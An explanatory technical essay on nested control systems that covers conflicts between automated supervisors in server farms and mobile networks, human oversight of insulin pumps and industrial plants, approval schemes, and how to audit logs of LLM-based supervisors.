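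An invented example shows why that wastes power. Suppose a machine uses 100 watts just to stay on, plus 100·f³ watts when it runs at a fraction f of its top speed. The work would keep four machines busy at full speed, which takes 800 watts. Five machines at 80% speed can do it with 756 watts, so slowing down helps at first. But eight machines at half speed need 900 watts, and ten at 40% need 1,064, because the extra machines use more power just to stay on than the lower speed saves.

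Heo and colleagues replaced the two policies with one that chose the speeds and the number of machines together. This cut energy use by more than 50% when the workload was not high, and kept delays acceptable.

### Finding a conflict

A diagram can reveal some conflicts. Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, draws an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. Each arrow gets a plus sign if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a closed loop shows whether the loop opposes a disturbance or amplifies it.

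One example is a web server with a speed policy, which sets the processor's speed according to load, and an admission policy, which turns requests away when responses are slow. A faster processor shortens the delay (−), a longer delay reduces the number of requests admitted (−), more requests raise the load (+), and a higher load makes the speed policy choose a faster processor (+). The product of these signs is positive, so the loop reinforces any change. If the load drops, the speed policy slows the processor, the delay grows, the server admits fewer requests, and the load falls further. Neither policy's own loop is positive, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

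The method needs no measurements, but it ignores strength and timing. In the server farm, the combined loop was still negative, and the warning came from both policies acting on the same delay. A negative loop can also be unstable if its corrections are too strong or too late, as with the thermometer supervisor that kept overheating and cooling its room.

Other conflicts appear only during operation, and detecting them takes time. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) simulates an energy-saving xApp that cuts the transmit power and pushes the data rate below its agreed minimum. The detector acts only after the rate has stayed there for 10 seconds, and the system then chooses a compromise power. An xApp that acts every half second would make 20 more decisions in that time. With a shorter wait, the detector would catch conflicts sooner but would also react to dips that end by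 themselves.

*Performance composability* (Heo, 2011) presents AdaptGuard, a program that detects vicious cycles in a running system. When it finds one, it disconnects the component responsible and substitutes cautious settings that don't respond to feedback. This can catch conflicts that the designers never listed, but the system loses whatever that component was doing well.

### One owner for each setting

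The simplest way to prevent direct conflicts is to let only one supervisor write each setting. In a data centre, for example, an efficiency controller slows a server's processor when there is little work, and a power limiter slows it when the server exceeds its power budget. If both set the speed, the efficiency controller can overwrite the power limiter and the server may overheat. In *No "Power" Struggles*, Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues let only the efficiency controller set the speed. The power limiter becomes a layer above it and adjusts the efficiency controller's target for how busy the processor should be. When the server uses too much power, the limiter raises this target, and the efficiency controller lowers the speed, which reduces the power.

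The drawback is a delay, because the power limiter has to wait for the controller below it. Raghavendra and colleagues accept brief violations of the budget, since a server takes time to overheat. A fuse can blow sooner, so their design can include a separate electrical limiter that works alongside the efficiency controller. When several managers send a server different power budgets, the server uses the lowest. This rule works well for limits but makes no sense for targets, because the lowest target may be as bad as the highest.

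Ownership also fails when different settings draw on the same resource. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real radio equipment with five phones. One xApp alone set the share of capacity for each of three groups of users, called slices. Another guaranteed a share to one phone in each slice. Both xApps changed only their own settings, but each guarantee was 40% of the cell's capacity, or 120% across the three phones, and no slice could receive more than 39%.

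In a 17-minute run, the detector logged 147 cases of a guarantee larger than its slice and 49 of guarantees larger than the whole cell. It also logged 11 episodes in which a slice's share kept changing, though Sinha and colleagues caution that ordinary traffic variations could have caused them. The counts can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur in working networks, because the researchers chose guarantees that would conflict every time and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The researchers also didn't measure whether the phones' service suffered. The base station treated the shares as weights rather than hard limits, and in parts of the run slices exceeded their shares 39% of the time. The experiment does establish that an owner needs authority over the whole shared budget, not just one of the settings that draw on it.

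### Priority, and a layer that decides case by case

Under fixed priority, the higher-ranked application's request always takes precedence. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) says an early framework for O-RAN conflicts used this method. Fixed priority needs only a ranked list and almost no computing, but it rejects the lower-ranked application's request even when that request would have done no harm.

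Wadud and colleagues compared fixed priority with a coordinating layer that evaluates each conflict separately. In their simulation of 13 base stations and 117 phones, a coverage xApp requests more transmit power when the signal is weak, while an energy-saving xApp requests less. The operator wants a signal of at least −95 dBm (values closer to zero are stronger). The layer predicts the signal strength after both requests and allows for an error of 3.36 decibels, which covered 95% of its prediction errors in earlier runs.

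Suppose one xApp asks for 1 decibel more and the other for 1 decibel less, so the prediction equals the present signal. The layer then has three options:

- At −90, even the worst case, −93.36, is strong enough. The layer lets both requests through.
- At −95, the result could fall on either side of the limit. The layer grants the increase but holds back the cut for up to two half-second cycles.
- At −102, even the best case, −98.64, is too weak. The layer grants the increase and blocks the cut.

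If the delay runs out while the result is still uncertain, the layer permits as much of the cut as is safe. At −92.5 this is 14%, because the power then rises by 0.86 decibels and the worst case is exactly −95.

| Rule | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Signal too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Coverage always wins | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
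| Judge each conflict | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

These are averages over 20 runs, and the coordinating layer did best on every measure. It saved only 0.7% of energy compared with fixed priority, and the signal was still too weak in more than half of the checks. Wadud and colleagues also report 30% fewer interventions. In the run they use for this figure, the layer fully intervened in 280 of 400 conflicts, but it also held back the cut in another 101 and let only 19 pairs of requests through unchanged.

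Two of the results are odd. The signal was too weak less often with the coordinating layer than with fixed priority, even though the coordinating layer never sends more power in any given conflict, because fixed priority grants the whole increase and blocks the whole reduction. Allowing every power reduction also used the most energy. Wadud and colleagues credit how their method manages each intervention, but this explains neither result. Something else in the simulation, such as the two other xApps that were running, may have contributed, so the ranking needs to be confirmed in another network before an operator relies on it.

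A coordinating layer needs a tested model of how each setting affects each result. Wadud and colleagues built one only for power and signal strength, and for any other pair their system falls back on an existing rule. The layer can also do harm by intervening in a conflict that was about to end. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, compares the expected loss from a conflict with the loss from intervening. Suppose a conflict would lose 10 units of service if left alone, while intervening would use up 3 units and reduce the conflict's loss to 4, for a total of 7. Intervening then saves 3 units. If the conflict will probably end soon and the expected loss is only 6, intervening loses 1 unit more than leaving it alone.

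### Optimising everything together

Joint optimisation replaces the separate decisions with one. In the server farm, Abdelzaher and colleagues calculated a figure for each of the three groups of machines:

Γ = λ⁴·(1 − U)² / (m³·U⁴)

Here λ is the group's workload, m is the number of machines switched on, and U is how busy they are. At the lowest energy use that keeps delays acceptable, the three figures should be about equal. A feedback loop adjusts speeds and machines to bring the figures closer together, which partly makes up for errors in the model. For mobile networks, *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution* describes QACM, a method that looks for the value of a shared setting that meets the service requirements of as many xApps as possible. This could sacrifice one important xApp to satisfy two minor ones, unless the designer weights them by importance.

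This approach can find solutions that no ranking would, such as running five machines at 80% speed. But someone has to express every supervisor's goal in the same units and revise the whole calculation when one of them changes, which often isn't possible. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009) note in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* that joint design isn't feasible when the designer can't see into all the modules, as with software that runs on many platforms. The same problem can arise in O-RAN, because a vendor may not want to reveal how its xApp works.

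For most systems, it is sensible to first give each shared budget one owner, then use fixed priority where safety clearly matters more than economy, and add a coordinating layer only for conflicts that still cause substantial losses. Joint optimisation is worth the effort when one organisation controls all the parts, as in the server farm.

### The arithmetic of stacking

Arranging competing supervisors in layers avoids many conflicts, but each layer has to be slower than the one below. Suppose the subordinate loop settles in one second and each layer must be ten times slower than the last. The first supervisor can then act every 10 seconds, the second every 100 seconds, and the third every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A fourth could act only every 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

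Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each supervisor gets its settings right in one change. If each needs five changes, the first still acts every 10 seconds but takes 50 seconds to settle. The second can then act only every 500 seconds, and the third only every 25,000, which is almost seven hours. A top layer that slow can set policy, but the layers below must handle emergencies.

Errors can also grow as they pass down through the layers. If each layer can double the error it receives, three layers can multiply it by eight. If each layer also adds a new error as large as the original, the total can grow to 3, then 7, then 15 times the original. These are worst cases, in which all the errors point the same way. Setting permitted ranges for what each layer passes to the next can stop this growth.

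Layers can work with less separation between their time scales. Raghavendra and colleagues stacked five power controllers, from the efficiency controller in each server to one that moved work between servers and switched off the idle ones. They ran at intervals of 1, 5, 25, 50 and 500 time steps, with ratios between neighbors of two to ten. A factor of ten throughout would have made the last interval 10,000 steps. In simulations based on records from 180 real servers, the coordinated stack lost 3% of performance and exceeded its power budgets 5% of the time. Without coordination, the same five controllers lost 12% and exceeded the budgets 7% of the time. When the researchers ran just two of the controllers without coordination on a real server under sustained heavy load, the server overheated. They sketch a stability proof for only the lowest two layers, so the evidence for the full stack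 comes from simulation.

Their design also shows that a supervisor needs more than results from the layers below, because results alone can't distinguish a lightly loaded controller from a restricted one. The slowest controller moves more work onto servers that seem to have room. If a power limit has slowed a server down, the controller could treat the server's lower output as spare room and add still more work. To prevent this, the lower layers report when they exceed their budgets, and the top layer corrects its readings for the processor's speed.

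### One supervisor over many controllers

In Bao and colleagues' EvoRIC, one slow layer trains a small language model, and many fast controllers each run a copy to divide transmit power among small base stations. The controllers send back records of what happened. The slow layer uses these records to update the model's weights by reinforcement learning, then distributes the new version. Each controller benefits from the experience of all the others, so a rare event in one place can improve the model everywhere.

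Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose 100 controllers have separate supervisors, and each update has a 1% chance of being bad. On average, one controller fails per round of updates, and its neighbours may be able to compensate. With a shared supervisor, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance per round that all 100 fail together, leaving no working neighbours to compensate. An operator can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few controllers first and waiting long enough to see the effect, but this slows the top layer further.

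In EvoRIC, each fast controller checks that the model returned the right number of power levels and stayed within the total power budget. If not, the controller divides the power equally. Because this fallback is local, it works even if every copy of the model fails at once. But the check would pass a division of power that met both conditions but worked badly. It also looks at only one controller at a time. Base stations on the same frequency interfere with one another, so decisions that are acceptable individually could still make the network perform poorly.

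## What people can oversee

The fast controllers in EvoRIC check their own power levels because no person could do it in time. People can still set the power budget beforehand, study the records afterwards and switch the system off. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, sort such activities into control and oversight. Control is the ability to start, restrict or stop an action, either as it happens or through limits set in advance. Oversight covers monitoring, review and the policies that govern a system. Someone who reads an insulin pump's glucose chart every evening has oversight of the pump, while someone who can stop it has control. Oversight prevents harm only if the person who notices a problem can get somebody to act in time.

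### What is possible at each speed

The layers of a single device can run at very different speeds. Messer and Breton (2023), in *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology*, describe an insulin pump whose software, Control-IQ, adjusts the flow of background insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day. It can also add a correction dose up to once an hour. The wearer enters three settings:

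- the basal rate, which is the background insulin per hour
- the carbohydrate ratio, which is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers
- the correction factor, which is how far one unit should lower blood glucose

If these settings change every two weeks, the pump makes about 4,000 adjustments between changes. Nobody could approve all of those adjustments, but most people could review a new basal rate every two weeks.

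| Layer | Time between decisions | Control a person can have | Oversight a person can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller inside a base station | Under 10 milliseconds | Limits set in advance, and an off switch | Alarms and later review |
| Insulin dosing in Control-IQ | 5 minutes | Extra doses or stopping the pump, but not approving each adjustment | Alerts, and charts at the end of the day |
| Targets for a distillation column | 5 minutes | Approving each target, if an operator does little else | Review after each shift |
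| Insulin settings | 1 to 2 weeks | Approving each change | Review of the data since the last change |

The pump and the column both act every five minutes. A plant can pay people to watch the column day and night, but the pump's wearer can't watch the pump while asleep.

Engineers have long built machines that run too fast for anyone to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the fuel injector, which works safely because its designers can describe the device and its operating conditions fully enough to set limits in advance. If designers can't foresee the conditions, somebody has to judge the system's actions as they happen. If the system is also too fast for that, people can't control it in either way.

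Even with a week to approve a new gain, an operator has real control only if they know what the gain does and have the authority to refuse it. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined result gives an automated process only "a veneer of human oversight".

### An operator's knowledge can go out of date

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice, yet has to step in when the plant is behaving strangely and the job needs more skill than usual. To take over, the operator also needs a sense of what the plant has been doing, which takes time to build up.

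An operator can learn how a single fixed controller responds, but a supervisor that retunes the controller can make that knowledge wrong overnight. Suppose Control-IQ predicts a glucose level of 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is 90 above its correction target. It gives 60% of the full correction, so with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit the dose is about 1.1 units, ignoring any insulin still active in the body. If a supervisor changes the factor to 40, the same prediction leads to a dose of 1.35 units. The correction factor also affects the doses the wearer requests and how strongly the pump varies the background insulin, so changing it alters three responses that the wearer had learned.

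Later experiments support much of Bainbridge's argument. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as presenting information.

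*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most still flew well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Out-of-date knowledge may therefore be a bigger problem than weakened manual skills. Neither study compared a fixed controller with one that a supervisor keeps retuning, so the extra harm from retuning is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

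### Good control can hide a fault

Bainbridge also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a failure by counteracting its effects until it no longer can. The X-15's adaptive gains hid the failure of one of two electronic channels in this way.

When a controller compensates for a problem, its supervisor can remove the remaining evidence of it. Suppose an insulin pump has a basal rate of 1 unit per hour and normally delivers about that much. An illness slowly makes the wearer less sensitive to insulin, and the pump keeps glucose steady by delivering 1.25 units per hour. The glucose chart looks normal, but the extra 25% is a warning to anyone who checks the pump's delivery. If the supervisor then raises the basal rate to 1.25, delivery matches the settings again and the warning disappears, even though the wearer is still ill. After three more rounds like this, the basal rate is 2.4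 units per hour. Both controllers have worked as designed, and only a comparison with the original setting shows that something is wrong.

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements and fail obviously. In a nested system, that means tracking how far the settings have moved, as well as how well the plant is performing.

### Taking over one layer can leave the other running

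Anyone who takes over a nested system has two controllers to think about. The X-15's pilot switched to a manual stick without disengaging the adaptive system, and operators of ground-based systems can easily make the same mistake.

The room with the heat pump was stable at a gain of 1,900 and unstable at 4,300. Suppose an operator switches the heat pump to manual for an hour of maintenance but leaves the supervisor on. The supervisor detects that the temperature isn't responding to the error, so it raises the gain by 400 every ten minutes. The gain has no effect while the heat pump is in manual. After an hour, the gain has risen from 1,900 to 4,300, and when the operator returns the heat pump to automatic, the temperature starts to swing more and more widely.

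If the operator switches off only the supervisor, any bad settings that made them intervene stay in force. A sensible design would freeze the supervisor whenever someone takes manual control and restore tested settings before automatic control resumes.

Disconnecting everything isn't always best. Messer and Breton explain that Control-IQ reduces background insulin in the hours after a dose, which lowers the risk from too large a dose. A wearer who stopped the automation before every manual dose would lose that protection.

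People also need time to take over. *Transition to Manual* (2014), a driving-simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after an automated car handed back control. That delay would hardly matter for blood glucose, but in the delayed plant from earlier, at ten steps a second, a gain of 1.5 would multiply the deviation more than sevenfold every second. The drivers also knew how their cars steered, whereas an operator who takes over after a retuning may first have to find out which settings are in use.

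### Responsibility for the pair

Several people can share responsibility for one dose of insulin. The maker of Control-IQ fixed its correction target and the value it uses for how long insulin stays active. The wearer and a clinician choose the three settings, perhaps with advice from another organisation's software, and the wearer gives doses at meals. If glucose falls dangerously low at night, each person may have made a reasonable choice given what they expected the others to do.

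Messer, who works for the pump's maker, and Breton analysed records from 20,764 Control-IQ users. More aggressive settings were associated with more time in the target range, but the number of doses users gave themselves predicted the results better than any setting did. The analysis can't establish causation, because users chose their own settings and habits, but it suggests how a supervisor could make a wrong adjustment. If someone skips meal doses during a stressful fortnight, a supervisor that tracks only glucose might raise the basal rate to compensate. When the person resumes meal doses, the total insulin could be too high.

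Each layer's builder can test that layer and still miss problems in how the two layers behave together, so someone needs to be responsible for their combined behavior, with access to both layers' data and the authority to stop either one. There is less research on this problem than on skills and takeovers, and that research contains more warnings than measurements.

### Retuning insulin delivery every two weeks

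Insulin delivery is the best-measured case of slow retuning. The main trial is *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (2025) by Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues at the University of Virginia. It involved 72 adults with type 1 diabetes using Control-IQ. The supervisor was software that built a digital twin of how each person's body handles glucose and insulin.

A copy of the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, describes three phases. Participants used their pumps as usual for two weeks. For four weeks they also received information about their glucose patterns and risks. For 16 weeks they had the full system, which added suggested pump settings every two weeks and a simulator for trying out changes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to go through the phases in this order or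 in reverse.

The main comparison was between the last four weeks on the full system and the two weeks of ordinary pump use, according to MedPath's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System*. UVA Center for Diabetes Technology (2025) reports that time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 72% to 77%, which is about 72 more minutes a day. HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%.

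This is a useful gain for people whose control was already good, but it isn't purely the effect of retuning. The full system combined new settings, information and a simulator. The four-week phase can show the effect of the information alone, but no phase separated the effect of the settings from that of the simulator. Everyone also knew which treatment they were receiving, which may have changed how carefully they managed their diabetes. On the other hand, half the participants used the full system first, and if they kept their improved settings afterwards, the comparison would understate the benefit.

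The supervisor only proposed changes. The registration calls its output "auto suggestions" and names no clinician who had to approve them. The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology describes people testing changes on their twins before adjusting their own systems, which implies that the wearer made the final decision. An earlier 31-person pilot worked similarly. Its registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) of Automated Insulin Delivery*, describes a program that showed users updated settings once a week.

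Kovatchev argues for involving the wearer because the wearer and the algorithm both make treatment decisions, so each has to adapt to the other. The simulator also helps people update out-of-date knowledge by letting them see how their pump would behave under a new setting before they use it.

This only works if the twin responds to insulin as the person would. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained neural-network twins on records from groups of 13 and 12 people. People often take insulin when their glucose is already high, so a network can learn that insulin predicts high glucose. The researchers tested for this by raising the insulin dose in the simulation and checking whether predicted glucose fell. The most accurate network at one-step forecasts had no built-in physiology. Another network included physiological information but still predicted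 that extra insulin would raise glucose. Adding a training penalty to enforce the right direction corrected this, but the network with the penalty was among the least accurate forecasters.

Someone who chose a twin by its forecasting score could therefore pick one that gives bad advice about doses. The Virginia trial used metabolic models, which describe how the body processes sugar, so this result doesn't count against it. The result matters for future work because, in UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026), Kovatchev calls for a move from metabolic models to AI that learns from data.

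### Weekly changes for people who inject

*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a McGill University trial of weekly retuning without a pump. The 84 participants had type 1 diabetes, injected insulin several times a day and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. Everyone wore a glucose sensor and used a phone app that calculated doses, which they injected themselves. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm also used the past seven days of glucose data to recommend new app settings each week.

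Over 12 weeks, average HbA1c fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the algorithm and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.05 to 0.75). Neither group had severe low glucose. However, sensor readings showed no difference between the groups in time spent in, above or below the target range. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference and that the sensors were less accurate than newer types. Three earlier trials of similar systems had found no improvement in glucose control, so this result needs repeating.

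In the trial, the algorithm made 504 recommendations, and participants overrode 41 (8%). When the accumulated change in a setting passed 30%, a member of the clinical team had to approve it before the participant received it. This happened 50 times, and the clinicians approved every change without modification.

Those 50 approvals may mean that the algorithm was right every time, or that the reviewers had stopped looking for reasons to refuse. Even if the reviewers were careful, 50 approvals are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. A better test would be to mix a few deliberately bad recommendations into the queue in a simulation and count how many the reviewers catch.

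The two trials can't show which method is better, because the Virginia participants started with much lower HbA1c and already had automated pumps. The trials also differed in what a person could see. The McGill participants injected every dose themselves, so a change in settings showed up in the next number on the app. In the Virginia trial, much of the effect came from small adjustments that the pump made automatically.

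### The December 2025 guidance

Official advice for industry is more cautious than either trial. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies in the US, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as dams, power grids and factories.

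CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a human is in the loop. They single out AI that is "actively updating control logic", which is close to what a supervisor does. For this kind of AI, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger points at which a person can intervene, because problems can otherwise escalate before operators know about them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

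To prepare for failures, they ask operators to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. If a learned supervisor has been tuning a PID controller, the PID controller is the conventional automation, but the supervisor may have changed its gains, so the plan must also restore the tested ones.

The agencies recommend detecting drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from a model's training data, by recording a known good state and looking for departures from it. This fixed reference would reveal the gradual change in basal rate in the earlier example. They also recommend updating models with new data, which is riskier when the plant producing the data is slowly failing.

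Under the guidance, operators should also keep up their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Owners should agree on each party's role with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any firm that integrates the two. They should also ask vendors to report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator decide when to disable its features. These steps cover most of the problem of split responsibility, but the guidance doesn't include trials of whether they work.

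### Three ways to approve changes

Approving each change gives a person the most direct control, but it works only if changes are rare. Reviewing the McGill algorithm's 504 recommendations would take about eight hours at one minute each, spread over 12 weeks. The traffic supervisor described earlier makes 480 rounds of decisions a day, so reviewing them at the same pace would take eight hours every day. A reviewer who approves nearly every change may also stop paying attention, and the approval then mostly shifts blame to the reviewer.

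Approving a range in advance takes a person much less time, since the supervisor can act freely inside it. The person makes the important decision without time pressure, perhaps with a stability analysis at hand. But the range must suit conditions nobody has seen yet, and a bad sequence of changes can stay inside it.

The McGill trial combined the two methods. The algorithm's recommendations went straight to participants until the total change reached 30%, when a clinician had to approve it. Clinicians therefore reviewed about one change for every ten recommendations. But each approval resets the starting point, so reviewers can miss a large cumulative change. If a dose begins at 20 units and clinicians approve three increases of about 30%, it goes to 26, then 34, then 44. The dose has more than doubled, although no reviewer saw an increase of much more than 30%. Showing reviewers the original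 dose as well would fix this.

Reviewing changes afterwards takes the least effort and doesn't slow the supervisor. Reviewers can also find patterns that a single change wouldn't reveal, such as a setting that always moves in the same direction. But reviewing afterwards can't prevent the first harm. A supervisor that acts every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift before anyone reviews them, and the distillation column's targets drifted badly within an hour. This method suits changes that have mild effects and are easy to reverse.

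For most nested systems, the best arrangement is for people to approve a range of settings in advance, individually approve any change outside it, and regularly review how far the settings have moved. Approving every change is worth the effort when mistakes are serious and the supervisor acts no more than a few times a week. Messer and Breton's advice on pump settings fits that pace. They recommend changing settings by 10 to 20%, then waiting a few days to see the effect, or correcting sooner if low glucose becomes much more common.

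### When people are too slow

Waiting for people to act can also do harm. In the McGill trial's control group, participants and their physicians made only 65 changes in 12 weeks. HbA1c rose by at least half a percentage point in 21% of that group, compared with 2% of those who had the algorithm. One participant contrasted the weekly advice with hospital visits six months apart. The case for automatic action is stronger in faster systems. The F-16 student who passed out in a turn survived because the aircraft's collision-avoidance system acted without needing approval.

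These examples support less than they seem to. The McGill algorithm worked faster than the clinic, but participants could still refuse its recommendations. The F-16's system carried out a manoeuvre that engineers had designed and tested in advance, and didn't retune anything. The equivalent for a nested controller is an automatic return to tested settings, after which a person can decide whether the supervisor should resume.

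Some supervisors have to change settings within seconds, as when a jet gains speed. A gain schedule handles this well because engineers can inspect and approve the whole table before the flight. A learned supervisor that must retune quickly in conditions its designers can't list is harder to oversee. People can't approve its choices in advance with much confidence or follow them as they happen. An automatic gate may help, but its designers face the same unforeseen conditions. Manheim and Homewood argue that developers should ask whether meaningful supervision is possible in a given use. If it isn't, the safer choices are to slow the supervisor down, restrict it to a few tested settings, or leave it out.

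## Auditing a hierarchy of controllers

When a plant with two layers of control performs badly, each layer can appear to have worked correctly, because the subordinate followed its settings and the supervisor chose settings that seemed reasonable at the time. To find out which layer needs repair, an auditor can list the settings, record every change, replay the record, hold each layer fixed in turn, and test the pair with deliberate faults. These steps come from separate studies and from the failures described earlier, and nobody has yet tested them as one procedure.

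### List every setting

The inventory should start from what the software allows each program and person to change, because design documents go out of date. Here is part of an inventory for the heated room.

| Setting | Who can change it | Permitted values | Largest change | Default | What enforces this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Supervisor, resident | 16 to 22 °C | 0.5 °C every 20 minutes | 20 °C | Gate |
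| Gain | Supervisor, engineer | 400 to 1,500 | 200 every 20 minutes | 900 | Gate |
| Gate's temperature limit | Engineer | 23 °C | None without review | 23 °C | Password |
| Supervisor's prompt | Software vendor | Any text | Any | Version 12 | Nothing |

The gain's upper limit is 1,500 because the loop is stable at that value even in the room with half the heat capacity. The last row is already an audit finding because the vendor can rewrite the prompt without anyone in the building knowing. A prompt can matter as much as a gain, as the distillation study showed when one added instruction ended the drift. The inventory should therefore include the supervisor's prompt, model version and sampling settings, along with the gate's limits and the version of its twin.

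Listing values side by side also exposes conflicts. An inventory of the distillation column would have shown that 99% was both the target for the top product and its upper safety limit. The auditor should then test the permissions on a twin or a spare controller by trying to set a gain of 4,300 from each account and checking that the software rejects the value.

### Record every change

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile-network supervisor whose output is close to a usable audit record. In the test, a robot dog carried a 5G camera between two indoor cells. The researchers deliberately chose bad handover settings, so the connection kept jumping between them. The language model GPT-4.1-mini read batches of events, requested logs and current settings, and proposed new values. It couldn't write to the network itself,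 so separate software made each change after an operator approved it.

In the record below, the signal evidence, settings, reason and approval come from the published dialogue, and the model name comes from the paper's description of the system. The other details, including the age of the newest reading, are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 417, at 14:05:10 |
| Evidence seen | Device 17 keeps moving between two cells; signal differences under 1 decibel; newest reading 40 seconds old |
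| Old values | Offset 2 decibels, hysteresis 2 decibels, time-to-trigger 100 milliseconds |
| New values | Offset 4 decibels, hysteresis 4 decibels, time-to-trigger 320 milliseconds |
| Stated reason | The old values react to brief, small changes in signal |
| Supervisor | GPT-4.1-mini, dated version, prompt 12, full prompt and answer saved |
| Subordinate | Base-station software 3.2 |
| Check | Passed; all three values at least 2 steps inside their limits |
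| Approval | Operator on duty, 14:06:02 |
| Confirmed | New values read back from both cells, 14:06:20 |
| Outcome | 2 handovers in the next 30 minutes, 19 in the 30 minutes before |

An auditor who has both the evidence and the old values can check the reason. Under the standard formula for this type of handover, a device moves when the new cell's signal is stronger by more than the offset plus the hysteresis, which total 4 decibels here. Differences below 1 decibel shouldn't have triggered a handover unless the cells had a further offset that the dialogue leaves out. That is quite possible, since the published dialogue is simplified, and the new settings may have been right anyway, but an auditor would have to ask about the discrepancy.

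The outcome has to be measured. In the dialogue, the model ended the case by reporting that behaviour was "expected to stabilize", which is only a prediction. Ngo and colleagues measured the camera's frame rate separately.

The log should also include blocked proposals, failed calls and decisions to change nothing. Otherwise an auditor can't tell a supervisor that chose to make no changes from one that was disconnected. Neither controller should be able to edit or delete entries.

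Plant measurements have to be frequent enough to capture what the inner loop did. Rosenthal's software didn't save the column's movements between the supervisor's five-minute decisions. In one example with finer data, the true peak deviation was about 2.7 times the peak in the five-minute samples. The missing data also made it impossible to compare recovery times. Storage limits don't justify such gaps, since saving all 82 variables of that simulated column every second would take less than 60 megabytes a day.

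### Replay the log

An auditor can replay a rule-based gate exactly. In the distillation study, the gate logged nine margins for each proposal, one per constraint. A margin is the distance to the limit, and it is negative if the simulated column violates that limit. The gate blocked a proposal if any margin was below −0.000001. In one case, the simulated top product exceeded its limit of 0.99 by 0.000483, so the margin was −0.000483 and the gate blocked the proposal.

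Rosenthal added the small tolerance partway through the evaluation because the simulation left rounding errors of around 0.00000001, which made a column exactly at its specification count as unsafe. Changing a safety rule mid-test would normally worry an auditor, but Rosenthal documented the reason, left the limits alone and kept the unadjusted margins in the log, so anyone can recalculate the verdicts with another tolerance.

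Rosenthal then recalculated the verdicts for all 1,839 proposals from the margins and found no mismatch with the stored verdicts. By the study's own definitions, the gate had detected and blocked every unsafe proposal. Rosenthal describes the check as "an audit of log consistency rather than an independent oracle" and doesn't present the result as a success. The margins came from the gate's own twin. If the twin had been wrong, the margins would have been wrong too, but the recalculated verdicts would still have matched. The early targets that started the drift also count as correctly accepted, because all nine of their margins were positive.

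Testing the gate's safety requires evidence from outside the gate. For an accepted change, the auditor can rerun the twin with the targets and feed conditions that actually followed, then compare its prediction with what the plant did. The rerun is necessary because the gate's simulation assumed that neither the targets nor the feed conditions would change for 30 minutes. A blocked change has no real outcome to compare, so the auditor needs a second simulator that shares as little as possible with the twin.

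### Why a language model is hard to replay

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Rosenthal ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at a temperature of 1, and repeating a run with the same random seed did not reproduce it exactly. The study therefore compared groups of runs instead of matching them one to one.

The model may also have changed since the original decision. Rosenthal warns that companies with private weights can update a model without notice or withdraw the version named in a log. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights if they are published, although running them at a different numerical precision can still change some answers.

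Even an accurate record of the request may not describe what ran. Rosenthal's software requested that the model's step-by-step reasoning be off at the start of each decision. The hosting company's software ignored this setting, and the answers still came with reasoning. A log should therefore contain both the requested settings and any evidence of what the host did.

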